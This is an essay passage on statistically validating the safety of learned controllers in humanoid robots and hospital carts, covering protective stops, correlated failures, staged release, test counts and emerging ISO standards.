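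A speed limit does little to make falls less dangerous. If the robot's centre of mass dropped by 80 cm, the fall would release about 630 joules even if the robot were standing still beforehand. Michele Silva, of a functional safety engineering firm, warns in Mint that a humanoid that loses power can fall and crush someone. Neura's founder says that 4NE1 tries to recover its balance after a fault and collapses onto itself if it can't. Neura could test that claim by making the robot fall many times beside a dummy.

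An independent protective stop is a separate device that halts the robot when something gets too close. Suppose a controller steers the robot towards a collision once in 100 hours and the stop fails 1 time in 1,000. If the two failures are independent, the robot collides once in 100,000 hours. But if one in ten of those collisions would be with a glass door, which the stop's scanner also misses, the robot collides about once in 1,000 hours. An evaluator can reduce this risk by using a different kind of sensor for the stop, such as ultrasound.

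Testing can't easily show that failures are independent when they are very rare. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which researchers ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. In a hypothetical case, three versions each fail once in 10,000 hours, and two fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would most likely show no joint failures, and an engineer who assumed independence would calculate a system failure rate more than 300 times too low.

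Newer safety systems may make independence harder to argue for. Nvidia has announced one for humanoids that uses sensor data to detect hazards and stops the robot when conditions are unsafe. A company executive told the Wall Street Journal that "the safety brain and the functional brain" need to communicate often. Frequent communication could prevent unnecessary stops, but an error in shared data could affect both systems. A protective stop also works only when stopping is safe, as it is for a wheeled cart on a level floor but not for a humanoid halfway through a step.

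The most direct protection is to keep people away from the robots. The American company Agility runs humanoids inside a Plexiglas cage in an auto-parts factory. The safety argument then depends on the cage and its gates instead of the learned controller, but only while the robots stay inside.

Gradual release limits how many people face a risk that nobody has measured yet. A maker might start with ten carts in one hospital, count failures, and add more carts if the count stays low. The formula from Littlewood and Strigini can help set the size of each step. If the next stage involves as many hours as all the earlier ones together, an observer with no prior opinion should put the probability of a failure in it at 50 percent. If it adds only a tenth as many hours, the probability is 9 percent. These figures apply if the new hospitals resemble the old ones; otherwise, they need the corrections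 for changed frequencies.

Counting has to continue after release, and it depends on staff reporting what happens. If staff report only one contact in three, 3,000 trips without a report put the contact rate below 0.3 percent rather than 0.1 percent. A fleet of 1,000 robots running day and night accumulates about 720,000 hours in a month, so if the maker changes the controller every month, no version reaches 3 million hours. Pooling the versions assumes that no update made the robots more dangerous, an assumption the maker has to justify separately.

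### Whether other evidence only moves the uncertainty

A sceptic may object that none of this removes the uncertainty. A prior belief that the robot is safe needs its own justification, and a proof leaves open whether the real robot behaves like the model. Littlewood and Strigini give some support to this view. They consider a development method that has succeeded in all *n* of its previous uses. For an observer who started with no opinion, the probability that it succeeds next time is

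(*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

After five successes, that leaves a 14 percent chance of failure, and even this assumes that the new product is similar to the old ones. A long test of the new product without failures would add confidence, but the researchers find that combining the two kinds of evidence doesn't improve the conclusion dramatically.

Moving the uncertainty helps if the new question is easier to test. Suppose the humanoid's filter can fail only when the scanner misses an obstacle or the robot doesn't move as commanded. The collision rate is then at most the sum of the two fault rates, even if the faults aren't independent. To keep the collision rate under 1 in 1,000 crossings, the evaluator can allow each fault on 1 crossing in 2,000. Showing this with 97.5 percent confidence for each fault, and so 95 percent overall, takes about 7,400 fault-free checks of the scanner and as many of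 the robot's motion.

That is more than the 2,995 clean crossings a direct test would need, but both sets of checks would take about 41 hours at ten seconds per check. The crossings would take about 550 hours if each needed ten minutes to set up a new arrangement and one minute to run. This saving holds only if the checks sample the objects and movements that the robot will encounter.

I think the reply succeeds for moderately low rates, but the sceptic is right about the lowest ones. To show a collision rate below one in a million crossings, the evaluator would need more than 7 million checks of each assumption. The list of assumptions would also have to be complete to the same standard, which no number of checks can establish. Littlewood and Strigini concluded in 1993 that no method available at the time could validate extremely high dependability in systems that rely on complex software.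 A learned controller is harder to analyse than the programs they had in mind.

### Standards for humanoids

Hsu (2026) argues in *Physical AI commercialization's safety gap* that existing robot safety frameworks suit predictable machines in controlled surroundings, not robots that make their own decisions in changing ones. For humanoids, part of the gap concerns balance. An expert panel at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is working on the danger from robots that lose stability, which the planned standard ISO 25785-1 will cover. According to Mint, the panel expects to publish a standard by mid-2028.

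The article mentions no required number of test scenarios. A stability standard could set strict requirements for falls without testing whether a robot avoids unfamiliar obstacles. ISO 13849 doesn't set a number of scenarios for testing a learned controller either, since its performance levels are failure rates for safety functions.

A future standard could set the number of test scenarios, but that number would mean little unless the standard also required an independent tester to draw the scenarios at random from a published population.
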